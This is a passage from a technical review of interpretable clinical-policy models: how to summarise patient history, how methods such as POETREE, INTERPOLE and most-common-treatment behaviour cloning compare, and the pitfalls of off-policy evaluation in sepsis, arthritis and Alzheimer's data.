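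Adding the right feature can also shorten a policy. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) simulated physicians who treat a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. If today's test is negative, a decision tree that uses only that result can't determine whether treatment should continue. Adding the feature "positive test in the last three visits" reduces the policy to a single yes-or-no question.

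Real records don't come with the right feature for summarising history. The belief state would work in theory, and most researchers use a recurrent neural network in practice, but both are hard to read.

### Belief states and recurrent networks

A belief state has one probability for each hidden state. A reader can easily follow one that covers three stages of a disease, but one that covers the 716 patient states of ICU-Sepsis would be a list of 716 probabilities.

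A recurrent network processes a trajectory one step at a time and keeps updating a list of numbers, its hidden state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation and $a_{t-1}$ the previous action. The list might contain 64 numbers. Training adjusts $f$ so that the list helps predict the next action, but nothing makes any one number correspond to lactate or to the length of the illness. A chart of feature importance for the latest observation doesn't show the effect of earlier observations and actions, which is contained in $h_{t-1}$.

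Pace and colleagues asked five British clinicians to rate, out of ten, how well they could understand several models of when physicians order brain scans for suspected Alzheimer's disease. A recurrent network with a feature-importance analysis averaged 0.3, and a decision tree without history averaged 9.3. But the tree predicted the scans barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 53.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which physicians took an action than to a randomly chosen case in which they didn't. On a percentage scale, guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

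### Summaries made by hand

History truncation keeps a window of recent observations and actions, while history aggregation condenses all the values of a variable so far into one number. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a patient who has rheumatoid arthritis. Over five visits, the patient's disease activity index is 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1, and the patient has cancer at the second and third visits only. The table shows different summaries of this history at the fifth visit.

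| Summary | Disease activity | Cancer | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 9.1 | no | Everything earlier |
| Last three visits | 7.2, 8.4, 9.1 | yes, no, no | The peak at the second visit |
| Maximum | 10.5 | yes | When the peak occurred |
| Mean | 8.0 | 0.4 | The recent rise |
| Running sum | 39.9 | 2 | Whether a high total means severe disease or many visits |

The previous action alone is an even shorter summary. It contains no observations, but it reflects whatever the physician knew at the last step.

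Near the start of a record, a window has no data for its earlier steps. Matsson and colleagues repeat the first observation and fill in a default for earlier actions, such as a dose of zero. A tree then can't distinguish a patient who went untreated from one who has just arrived, unless it also has a feature for the number of steps so far.

A running sum can unintentionally contain such a counter. In the Alzheimer's data, each visit adds one to the count for its dementia category (normal, questionable or severe), so the counts add up to the number of visits. When Matsson and colleagues used logistic regression to predict scans from aggregates alone, sums scored 64.4, means 56.2 and maxima 55.6. Sums may have done better partly because they show how long a patient has been in the study. A rule that appears to describe dementia, such as "questionable at more than two visits", may therefore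 actually reflect time in the study.

### Learned summaries that a person can inspect

Instead of choosing features, researchers can let a model learn the summary and constrain it so that some part is readable.

Prototype sequence networks, such as the one Matsson and Johansson used to evaluate the AI Clinician, base their predictions on a patient's similarity to a few real patients. Penalties during training keep these prototypes distinct and representative of groups of patients. Reading the prototypes' charts doesn't reveal why a new patient is closer to one prototype than another, because a recurrent network computes the similarity. Matsson and colleagues allowed up to 30 prototypes for sepsis, which would be many charts for a person to read.

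INTERPOLE, a method from 2021, uses a belief state small enough to draw. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, applied it to brain scans for 1,737 patients in the ADNI data. There are three states (normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia), so each belief $b$ is a point in a triangle. The belief changes by Bayes' rule after each visit, but the probabilities in the rule come from physicians' actions as well as test results. They describe what physicians appear to believe, which may be wrong. Each action $a$ has its own point $\mu_a$, and actions with nearby points are more likely:

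$$\pi(a|b) = \frac{e^{-\eta\|b-\mu_a\|^2}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\eta\|b-\mu_{a'}\|^2}}.$$

Suppose the belief is 20% normal, 60% impaired and 20% dementia. If the point for ordering a scan is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the point for not ordering one is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the belief's squared distances from them are 0.06 and 0.32. With $\eta = 5$, the probability of a scan is 79%, and with $\eta = 10$ it is 93%. The decision boundary is the line at equal distance from the two points.

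Explaining physicians' decisions correctly depends on separating what they believe from what is true. In one simulation by Hüyük and colleagues, the doctor believed that a test missed the disease less often than it really did. INTERPOLE correctly found that the doctor declared patients healthy at about 90% confidence. A rival method that estimated the test's true accuracy predicted much the same behaviour but put the threshold at about 70%. Matching physicians' actions is therefore not enough to show that an explanation of them is right.

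Nine clinicians from four countries all preferred the path of beliefs to the raw record. This shows that the format is attractive, but the accuracy of the beliefs can't be checked because the ADNI data don't record what physicians believed. The method also needs a short list of states that clinicians accept, and sepsis has no obvious one. On the simulated rule about three tests, INTERPOLE scored 84, compared with 99 for POETREE. Pace and colleagues object that INTERPOLE can't explain why scans stop once a patient has a diagnosis of dementia, and they blame the shape of its decision regions. But a straight line can separate the corner for mild impairment from the other two corners, so the cause may be the particular boundary INTERPOLE learned.

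POETREE is a decision tree that summarises a patient's history in a vector and updates it at each visit. At each node, the patient goes right with probability $\sigma(w\cdot x + b)$, where $x$ contains the latest observation and the history vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Each leaf contains action probabilities, a new history vector for the next visit and a prediction of the next observation. The tree starts with one split, and training keeps a further split only if it improves performance on validation data. To make the result readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the largest weight at each node, which leaves an ordinary threshold on one variable.

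POETREE gives the physician a slightly different tree at each visit. For a patient with mild impairment and a small hippocampus (a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease), the tree recommends another scan. At the next visit, it may recommend one even if the hippocampus looks acceptable, provided the dementia rating has changed. The clinicians gave POETREE 8.3 out of ten and INTERPOLE 7.3. However, simplifying the trees by removing their smaller weights changes the policy. Matsson and colleagues found that this reduced performance drastically, so they tested the unsimplified trees, which few people could follow.

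Contextualised policy recovery keeps the network for the history and makes only the current decision readable. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, write

$$P(a_t = 1) = \sigma(\theta_t\cdot x_t), \qquad \theta_t = g(x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $g$ is a recurrent network. For each patient at each step, $g$ produces the coefficients of a logistic regression on the current observations. A physician can see how much temperature or creatinine counts for this patient today, but not why it counts for more than it did yesterday.

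On antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive-care patients, this method scored 82, compared with 83 to 84 for recurrent networks and 57 for a logistic regression with fixed coefficients. But after the first step, the method's coefficients fell mainly into two groups, depending on whether the patient had received antibiotics at the previous step: 99.8% of patients in one group had, and 99.3% in the other hadn't. A logistic regression with the previous prescription as an input would be much harder to beat. On the Alzheimer's scans, Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each combination of earlier features and visit, which scored 71, compared with 72 for their own method.

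They also offer a version in which every past observation adds its own term to the log-odds. The terms shrink with age. With a decay setting of 0.5, for example, the terms for successively earlier visits are multiplied by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. This version scored 79 to 80 on antibiotics. It shows how much each earlier observation contributed, although networks still generate the coefficients.

### A comparison on four datasets

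Most of these methods were first compared with simple models that had little or no history, which is not a fair test of whether the summary has to be learned. Matsson and colleagues gave the simple models history too, comparing seven hand-made summaries with learned ones on four tasks: ordering scans for suspected Alzheimer's disease, choosing drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, and giving fluids and sedatives to intensive-care patients with COPD, a chronic lung disease.

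The researchers held out 20% of each task's data for testing. For each combination of model and summary, they trained five candidates with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They repeated the process on five splits and averaged the results. The models predicted what physicians would do next, so a high score means a model captures current practice, not that its policy is good for patients.

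The scores in the table are AUROCs. The hand-made summaries use running sums and ordinary decision trees, and the last four rows are for models that use the full history.

| | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,605 | 4,391 | 20,932 | 7,977 |
| Possible actions | 2 | 8 | 25 | 25 |
| Median number of steps | 3 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| **Tree:** current observations | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
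| Previous action | 53.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Both | 54.3 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| Both, with aggregates | 65.0 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Same, with two earlier steps | 65.3 | 96.4 | 92.6 | 96.8 |
| **Full history:** prototypes | 66.7 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| POETREE | 62.8 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 81.9 |
| Contextualised policy recovery | 68.7 | – | – | – |
| Recurrent network | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

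For arthritis and COPD, a tree with a hand-made summary does about as well as the recurrent network. On sepsis it trails by 3.4 points. A neural network without recurrence scored 95.3 with the same summary, so using a tree accounts for 3 points of the gap, and using the summary instead of the full history accounts for only 0.4. More history would not help much here, as the row with two earlier steps also shows.

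POETREE did worse on sepsis than a plain tree that used only current observations, even though Matsson and colleagues left out the simplification that makes it readable. Its leaves can hold probabilities for any number of actions, but its first tests all used tasks with two actions, and the sepsis task has 25. The prototype network did much better and is the strongest learned alternative across the four tasks. Contextualised policy recovery currently handles only two actions, so it appears only in the Alzheimer's column.

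### Why the previous dose scores so well

In sepsis, the last dose predicts the next one much better than 18 current measurements do, because doses often stay the same from one time window to the next. Suppose physicians keep the same dose in 90% of windows. A rule that repeats the last dose is then right 90% of the time, but it misses every decision to start, change or stop a drug, which are the decisions people most want explained.

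Matsson and colleagues looked for this weakness by grouping sepsis patients according to how quickly their NEWS2 score, an early-warning score based on vital signs, was changing. Logistic regression on the previous dose had a lower AUROC than the prototype network, by 10.5% and 9.2% in the groups whose scores fell and rose fastest, and by 7.1% and 6.7% in the two more stable groups. When the regression also used the current observations, the gap was between 3.2% and 4.0% in all four groups.

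A tree using only the previous dose did poorly in the early windows, when physicians are still deciding what to give, and well in the later ones. Matsson and colleagues suggest that this is because patients' conditions stabilise and physicians then repeat the same treatment. These data contain many late windows, which raise the tree's average performance.

A policy that relies on the previous dose can also repeat its own mistakes. In the records, a physician chose the previous dose, and it reflected information about the patient. When the tree chooses the doses, the previous dose is the tree's own output, so a mistaken dose in one window makes the same dose more likely in the next.

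The previous dose is still worth including, because it often affects what treatment is sensible and omitting it makes the model of physicians' behaviour much worse. But researchers should report the score separately for steps at which the treatment changed.

### The price of a short summary

For arthritis, Matsson and colleagues measured how performance varies with tree size for each summary of history. They trained 500 trees per summary, grouped them by number of leaves and scored the best in each group at visits where the patient switched drugs. A tree given current observations, the previous action and aggregates needed around 30 leaves to come close to the best performance. A reader can follow a single patient's path through such a tree, since a balanced tree with 32 leaves has only five questions on each path, but understanding all 30 rules together is much harder. A tree that uses only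 the previous drug has at most about ten leaves, but it is that small because it leaves out the reasons for switching.

Simple models also handle rare cases poorly. When patients changed drugs, predictions from logistic regression without aggregates mostly matched the recurrent network's, but the regression confused an uncommon combination therapy with two more common treatments.

A coarse summary also affects off-policy evaluation, because importance weights contain the inverse probabilities of physicians' actions. Matsson and colleagues multiplied these inverses over successive arthritis visits. The median product grew much faster when the model used only the previous action, with or without current observations, than when it also had aggregates or the full history. For example, if one model gives each recorded action a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.8, the products after ten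 visits are 2.9 and 9.3.

Smaller products of weights do not guarantee a better estimate of a new policy's return. Suppose physicians give a drug in half of all cases, including 90% of those where the patient is already taking it and 10% of the others. For a new policy that always switches, a coarse model that ignores whether the patient is already taking the drug gives a weight of 2 per step, while a finer model that includes this gives 10. The larger weight is correct because physicians rarely switch, and the smaller one obscures how little data there is on the new policy's choices.

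Richer summaries also need data from enough patients. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) finds that estimating physicians' behaviour from history can make evaluation less accurate in small samples but improves it considerably as the sample grows. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* reports a similar benefit in large samples, even when the true behaviour depends only on the current state. With a few hundred patients, a short summary may therefore give a more accurate evaluation, even if a longer one describes practice more fully.

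A high AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. On the sepsis data, adding the previous dose to logistic regression raised the AUROC from 82.1 to 91.3, but it also raised the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies) from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The same change lowered the decision tree's error from 0.3 to 0.1. Since importance weights use the probabilities themselves, researchers should check a model's calibration before using it for evaluation.

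### Keeping only the moments of disagreement

Dropping most of the time steps also reduces what a person has to read. If physicians always treat a certain kind of patient the same way, the records can't show whether another treatment would work better. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore computes a policy only at decision points, where physicians treated similar patients differently.

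The data came from 15,653 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III in which blood pressure was dangerously low, recorded hourly for up to 72 hours. The four possible actions were giving fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. The similarity between two patient states is a number from 0 to 1 based on 20 features, weighted by how well they predict treatment. An action counts as valid in a state if clinicians took it in at least 20 states whose similarity to that state is 0.95 or more. A state with two or more valid actions is a decision point.

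The method then groups the decision points into clusters. It splits a cluster if the patients in it who received different treatments also differ noticeably in their average features. It also splits clusters that patients often leave and re-enter within three steps, because a learned policy could exploit such loops to postpone a bad outcome indefinitely. This produced 33 clusters, compared with 750 states in the AI Clinician. Each trajectory becomes a short list of the clusters the patient passed through, followed by survival or death.

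Intensive-care physicians could inspect the recommendation for every cluster and discuss whether it made sense or might be due to confounding. Shorter trajectories also help with evaluation. If a fixed policy had an 80% chance of agreeing with physicians at each step, it would agree with them throughout about one in ten million trajectories of 72 hourly steps, compared with a third of trajectories with five decisions. Zhang and colleagues report effective sample sizes of about 1,900 from 3,914 test trajectories, and estimated returns of -0.93 to -0.94 for their policies against -1.11 for the physicians. They capped the largest 5% of the weights, which reduces variance but adds bias, so these figures are somewhat flattering.

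The main danger in selecting decision points is that physicians may treat two patients differently because they see a difference that the 20 features don't include. This is most likely at decision points, so the method concentrates the analysis where unmeasured confounders can do most harm. A history summary that leaves out too much makes the problem worse. For example, if two patients have the same blood pressure but one has already failed to respond to fluids, their different treatments may look like a disagreement between physicians. Researchers should therefore settle on a summary before they look for decision points.

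*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* addresses the limitation of fixed time steps differently, by letting the interval between treatments vary. It includes 3,910 synthetic stays of patients with low blood pressure. Researchers could use it to test whether a policy depends on the choice of a one-hour or four-hour step, though it doesn't identify the decisions that matter.

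### Choosing a summary and checking it

It makes sense to start by asking the people who made the decisions what they look back at. Their answers usually suggest an operation. "Has she ever had this drug?" suggests a maximum, "how much fluid has he had?" a sum, and "is it getting worse?" a difference between two readings. Every feature should use only information available before the decision, and its name should include its unit and time span, as in "highest lactate in the last 24 hours, mmol/L".

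The summary should start with the current observations and the previous action, with the dose in real units. Researchers can then add aggregates one at a time and keep those that improve predictions on validation data, especially when treatment changes. A recurrent network given the full history and an ordinary network given only the summary are useful for comparison, even if nobody intends to use them. If the ordinary network does clearly worse, the summary is missing something. If the two networks perform similarly but the tree does much worse, more history won't help, and the tree needs more leaves or better features.

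A summary that predicts physicians' actions can still leave out information needed to learn a better policy. Q-learning assumes that the summary and the action are enough to predict the reward and the next summary. If physicians overlook a slow rise in creatinine that often precedes death, a summary can predict their actions without including the rise, but a policy meant to improve on their decisions needs that information. Researchers should therefore also predict outcomes from the summary and check whether adding older data improves the predictions. The DMSD task from NeoRL-2 is good for practising this because the controller that produced its data uses a known summary: the current error, the running sum of errors and the latest change.

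| Check | Sign that the summary is too thin |
|---|---|
| Score only the steps at which treatment starts, stops or changes | The score falls sharply although the overall score is high |
| Score early steps and rapidly changing patients separately | Both do much worse than late steps and stable patients |
| Give a flexible model older observations as well | It predicts actions, next states or outcomes better |
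| Compare predicted probabilities with actual frequencies in each subgroup | Physicians gave a drug to 40% of patients for whom the model predicted 20% |
| Track the product of inverse probabilities over time | It grows much faster than with a recurrent network |
| Show a physician pairs of patients with the same summary but different treatments | An earlier event explains the difference |

Comparing pairs takes the most effort, but it is the only one of these checks that can identify information missing from the database. If physicians keep explaining the differences by what they saw at the bedside or wrote in free-text notes, adding more numerical history won't fix the summary.

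## Deriving a policy from what practitioners usually do

Once researchers have a readable summary of each patient's history, they can fit a decision tree that predicts what physicians will do. The simplest way to get an interpretable policy is to use that tree to recommend what physicians most often do for similar patients. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson and colleagues develop this idea for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. Behaviour cloning means imitating recorded decisions by supervised learning. The method needs no Q-function, and its basic form ignores outcomes.

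### Three rules for one leaf

The tree sorts patients into leaves, and the share of each treatment in a leaf estimates the physicians' action probabilities, $\hat\pi_b(a|s)$. The strictest rule always recommends the most common treatment. A looser rule keeps the $k$ most common treatments and rescales their shares so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a|s) = \begin{cases}\hat\pi_b(a|s)/Z_k & \text{if } a \text{ is among the } k \text{ most common}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

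where $Z_k$ is the combined share of those $k$ treatments. The outcome-guided rule picks one of them by its results:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,\in\,\text{Top-}k(s)} O(s,a),$$

where $O(s,a)$ is the average outcome among patients in the leaf who received treatment $a$.

Suppose that physicians gave treatment A to 60% of the patients in a leaf, of whom 80% survived; B to 25%, of whom 84% survived; and C to 15%, of whom 90% survived. The last column of the table shows how many of 2,297 six-step trajectories would match each policy at every step if the treatment proportions were always those in this leaf.

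| Rule | A | B | C | Weight of a matching step | Matching trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common ($k=1$) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 107 |
| Two most common | 71% | 29% | 0 | 1.18 | 866 |
| Three most common | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1 | 2,297 |
| Best outcome of two | 0 | 100% | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Best outcome of three | 0 | 0 | 100% | 6.67 | 0.03 |

The first formula gives every permitted treatment the same importance weight, $1/Z_k$, so raising $k$ makes the policy easier to evaluate and brings it closer to current practice. Raising $k$ tends to have the opposite effect on the outcome-guided rule, because it lets the rule choose rarer treatments.

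With $k$ above 1, the policy is effectively a shortlist from which the physician still has to choose. Matsson and colleagues suggest that the rescaled shares can guide this choice. The estimated value assumes that physicians would choose in exactly those proportions, but they would probably choose based on what they see at the bedside.

### Separate trees for switching

People with a chronic disease often stay on the same treatment from one visit to the next. In an ordinary tree for the arthritis data, many of the upper splits therefore only sort patients by their previous treatment, and the same clinical rules recur in several branches. Matsson and colleagues avoid this repetition by fitting two trees. One estimates the probability $p(s)$ that the patient switches treatment. The other learns only from visits at which a switch occurred, and estimates the probability $q(a|s)$ of each treatment.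 Together they give

$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) = \begin{cases}1-p(s) & \text{if } a = a_{\text{prev}}\\[4pt] p(s)\,\dfrac{q(a|s)}{1-q(a_{\text{prev}}|s)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous treatment. The division removes that treatment from the second tree's options. Suppose the first tree gives a 20% chance of a switch, and the second gives 10% to the current drug, 60% to drug X and 30% to drug Y. The combined model gives 80% to staying, 13% to X and 7% to Y.

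A third tree handles the first decision, which is easier to predict because most arthritis patients start with a TNF inhibitor, a drug that blocks an inflammatory protein. With all three trees, the AUROC for arthritis was 94.9, compared with 92.0 for a single tree and 91.8 for a recurrent network. The calibration error was 1.3, down from 2.7 with a single tree. In sepsis, the three trees scored 86.8 and a single tree 86.9, so using separate trees brought no benefit. Physicians adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously, and Matsson and colleagues argue that such care doesn't separate naturally into whether to switch treatment and what to switch to.

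The arthritis trees are easy to compare with ordinary practice. Patients often switch treatment after a period on no antirheumatic drugs or only a conventional one, especially if their disease is active. Those who switch from a conventional drug usually add a TNF inhibitor to it. In a large group of other patients, the chance of a switch at any visit is generally below 7%.

For that large group, the most-common-treatment policy never recommends a change. In the example with drugs X and Y, it would recommend X only if the chance of a switch exceeded 60%. If 7% of patients switch at each of four visits, about a quarter switch at some point, but this policy would switch none of them until they reached a leaf where switching is the norm. Matsson and colleagues also tried adding a constant of up to 0.5 to the switching probability. Estimated disease activity fell for most values of $k$, but the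 estimates became much more variable. This also moves patients off drugs that work, and Matsson and colleagues advise checking leaf by leaf whether the new probabilities make clinical sense.

### Results for arthritis and sepsis

The 1,565 arthritis patients came from the CorEvitas registry. All were starting their first biologic or targeted drug and had at least two years of follow-up. These newer drugs act on specific parts of the immune system. There were eight treatment options, and the reward was 10 minus the disease activity index at the next visit, where an index of 10 separates low from moderate activity. The 11,482 sepsis patients came from MIMIC-III, with up to 24 hours of data each. Their treatment options were the usual 25 dose pairs, and the final reward was +100 or -100.

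Matsson and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits, testing on half of the arthritis patients and a fifth of the sepsis patients. They compared their policies with a random one and four learned by reinforcement learning: Q-learning on clustered states, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network), BCQ and CQL. The table gives each policy's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling. The brackets show the range covering the middle half of the splits, and ESS is the effective sample size.

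| Policy | Arthritis: value | ESS | Sepsis: value | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | -1.1 (-1.2 to -1.0) | 779.0 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297.0 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406.1 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64.1 |
| Two most common | 0.0 (-0.2 to 0.2) | 566.1 | 74.6 (72.0 to 79.4) | 277.7 |
| Three most common | -0.5 (-0.6 to -0.2) | 639.2 | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 628.9 |
| Best outcome of two | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.7) | 19.2 | 80.7 (75.7 to 93.9) | 15.5 |
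| Best outcome of three | 3.2 (0.8 to 4.1) | 17.1 | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 6.9 |
| Q-learning | 0.0 (-4.2 to 3.7) | 3.0 | 86.0 (80.3 to 92.3) | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0 (-4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
| BCQ | -1.8 (-4.6 to 0.4) | 7.3 | 83.0 (76.3 to 88.2) | 19.3 |
| CQL | -0.9 (-5.3 to 1.2) | 5.7 | 67.3 (34.4 to 85.2) | 6.5 |
| Random | 1.7 (-4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

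The arthritis result is stronger. Always giving the most common treatment leads to an estimated average disease activity of 9.3, compared with 11.1 under the physicians, and the two ranges are far apart. The estimate has an effective sample size of 406 patients, compared with 3.0 to 7.3 for the reinforcement learning policies.

The evidence of improvement is weak for sepsis. The policy of choosing the most common treatment scores 2.5 points above the physicians, equivalent to 1.25 percentage points of survival, but it scored 66.8 or less in a quarter of the splits. The policy with three treatments varies less across splits and gains 3.5 points, or 1.75 percentage points of survival. But with an effective sample size of 629, the 95% margin on a single split is about ±2.6 points.

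The comparison with reinforcement learning also depends on how the researchers set up the algorithms. In sepsis, they softened the learned policies by giving every dose pair at least a 1% chance of being chosen. The recommended pair is then chosen 76% of the time, so the softened policy follows the recommendations through all six steps only 19% of the time. Softening makes more trajectories count, but the effect that Matsson (2025) reports in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* is small. For the arthritis Q-learning policy, the effective sample size rose from 3 to 5, out of 779 trajectories.

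Reinforcement learning can also stay closer to physicians' decisions than it did here. BCQ, for example, approaches imitation as its threshold rises. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, a study of sepsis treatment, adding an imitation term to a deep Q-network raised its agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906 without lowering its estimated value. Learning from outcomes therefore doesn't have to produce effective sample sizes as small as those in the table. But a policy that agrees with physicians on nine decisions out of ten has little room to improve on them.

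### Why random dosing came first

Random dosing had the highest score in the sepsis column, 97.9, which would mean a survival rate of about 99%. However, the outcomes of one or two patients largely determined each estimate.

About 86% of the patients in these data survived. If a single patient determines the estimate, it is +100 in about 86% of splits and -100 in the rest, so the mean over many splits would be about 72 but the median would be 100. The 97.9 in Matsson and colleagues' table is presumably a median, although they call the figures averages. It can't be a mean, because a quarter of the splits gave 59.7 or less and no estimate can exceed 100, which limits the mean to about 90.

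A policy can therefore score very well because it resembles nothing that physicians do. The deep Q-network scored 89.3, but with an effective sample size of 1.7, that is no better evidence than the score for random dosing. Even Q-learning and BCQ, with effective sample sizes of 14.0 and 19.3, rely on too few patients to support a claim of improvement. In arthritis, too, the random policy scored higher than the most common treatment, 1.7 against 0.7, with an effective sample size of 1.3. So any claim that a policy improves on physicians should come with the effective sample size and the score of a random policy under the same procedure.

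### When the majority is wrong

Recommending the usual treatment improves care if physicians' departures from it are mostly mistakes or habits. Matsson and colleagues assume that the data come from many practitioners, so that the most common choice reflects their collective judgement. Arthritis care varies a great deal. In a related group of 6,015 patients, Matsson found that most of those with long treatment histories had followed a sequence of drugs that no other patient shared.

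If the most common treatment is the wrong one, the policy gives it to even more patients. Suppose B is the best treatment in the leaf with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%. Physicians currently give B to a quarter of the patients, but the most-common-treatment policy would give it to none. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that imitation ignores outcomes and so reproduces practice instead of improving on it. This is slightly too strong for a policy that removes variation, because removing bad exceptions improves practice. But such a policy can't identify a better treatment that physicians seldom use.

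A policy derived from usual practice also lags behind changes in practice. In the registry data, which cover 2012 to 2021, TNF inhibitors were the most common first choice, but a newer class, JAK inhibitors, became more common in the later years. A tree fitted to the whole period gives decisions from 2012 the same weight as those from 2021. Researchers could fit the tree to recent years only, which would leave a smaller sample, or include the year as a feature and see whether the recommendations change.

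Evaluation may not reveal that the exceptions were justified. Suppose 60 of 100 patients in a leaf receive the usual treatment and 90% of them survive. Physicians treat the other 40 differently because they notice a complication that the records don't contain, and 75% of those patients survive. Overall survival is 84%, and importance weighting estimates that it would be 90% if everyone received the usual treatment. If only 70% of the patients with complications would survive on the usual treatment, the policy's true survival rate is 82%. The policy therefore lowers survival by two points when the evaluation shows a six-point gain, and the effective sample size of 60 is too large to raise concern.

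A similar bias could explain part of the arthritis result. Patients tend to stay on a drug that suits them, so the trajectories that match a policy of staying may come from people who would have done well anyway. Including disease activity in the model removes some of this bias, but the listed variables don't include how well a patient tolerates a drug.

Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may not be the best that the data could yield, but argue that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value". This is a convincing objection to a network whose score depends on two patients, because nobody can tell whether such a network is better or worse than the physicians. But a large effective sample size only limits the error due to chance and does not reduce confounding. The most-common-treatment policy is therefore most useful as a baseline. It is easy to build, a physician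 can read it, and its construction involves no search for high estimated values that could inflate its score. A more complicated policy should have to beat it on an estimate based on a comparable amount of data.

### Letting outcomes decide

The outcome-guided rule goes beyond imitation but loses much of the method's appeal. Its effective sample sizes, between 6.9 and 19.2, are roughly in the range of those for the better-supported reinforcement learning policies. The rule is also more exposed to confounding and can pick up the same bias against aggressive treatment that Liu and colleagues found in reinforcement learning policies. Matsson and colleagues warn that unmeasured confounders within the leaves may bias the estimated value upwards.

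Recorded variables can cause the same problem. Matsson and colleagues argue that patients in the same leaf have similar probabilities of receiving each treatment. In their view, if all confounders are recorded and the tree is deep enough, the remaining differences in treatment reflect only physicians' habits. But their trees had at most nine levels, and each leaf had to contain at least 1% to 5% of the training examples, depending on the setting, so a leaf could still include patients whose recorded severity differed. Testing on new patients corrects for treatments that did well in the training data by chance, but not for confounding, which is the same in both sets.

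A fixed $k$ also does not reflect how many patients received each treatment. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a minimum count, in a study of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. The method groups similar states and counts how often clinicians took each action in each group. Actions below the minimum keep their usual probability, and the remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest Q-value.

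If the example leaf contained 40 patients, 24 would have received A, 10 B and 6 C. With a minimum of 10, C keeps its 15%, and whichever of A and B has the higher Q-value gets 85%. With a minimum of 5, the treatment with the highest Q-value gets 100%, while a minimum of 15 leaves practice unchanged. In the ECMO data, this method's choices differed from clinicians' 71% less than those of unconstrained Q-learning did, and its value, estimated by fitted Q evaluation, was 1.28 units higher than that of imitation. That estimate depends on a value model fitted to very few patients. The Q-values also come from ensembles of trees that nobody could follow, so a version for readable policies would need a simpler model. The minimum count would be easy to add to the outcome-guided rule.

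Pei and colleagues use sampling to control how far the policy departs from practice. A language model trained to imitate physicians samples $N$ doses, and a separate value model chooses among them. If the value model ranks C highest in the example leaf, the policy gives C with probability $1-0.85^N$, which is 15% for one proposal, 39% for three and 80% for ten. This calculation ignores that selection also favors doses on which the value model's two estimates agree. On MIMIC-III, the policy's estimated value exceeded the clinicians' by 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Pei and colleagues caution that choosing from imitated proposals doesn't guarantee enough recorded cases of the selected dose. Another language model writes a rationale after the dose is chosen, so the rationale can't change the dose, but it may not reflect why the value model chose it.

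### Replication

No independent replication or published critique of the most-common-treatment method seems to have appeared. Matsson and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version at a symposium on machine learning for health in December 2025, and the thesis reports the same results. They have published their code, but the arthritis data require a commercial subscription, so outsiders without one cannot rerun the arthritis experiment, where the gain looks convincing. They can rerun the sepsis experiment, where the gain is uncertain.

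## Fitting trees and formulas to offline reinforcement learning targets

The outcome-guided rule compares treatments only after the tree has sorted the patients into leaves. Offline reinforcement learning can also let outcomes influence where the tree splits. IQL needs the least change to do this, because its last step, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), can replace the network with a decision-tree program that accepts a weight for each record.

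BCQ and CQL are harder to adapt. When there are only a few possible actions, they choose the one with the highest Q-value, so they have no supervised fitting step in which a tree could replace the network. A readable version has to imitate the trained network.

### Weighting a tree by advantage

*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes AWR's goal as the largest expected advantage over the behaviour policy, subject to a limit on how far the new policy departs from it. The solution is

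$$\pi^*(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_b(a|s)\,\exp\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

where a smaller $\beta$ permits a larger departure. AWR's weights approximate this policy. In a decision tree, each action's probability is its share of the total weight in the leaf.

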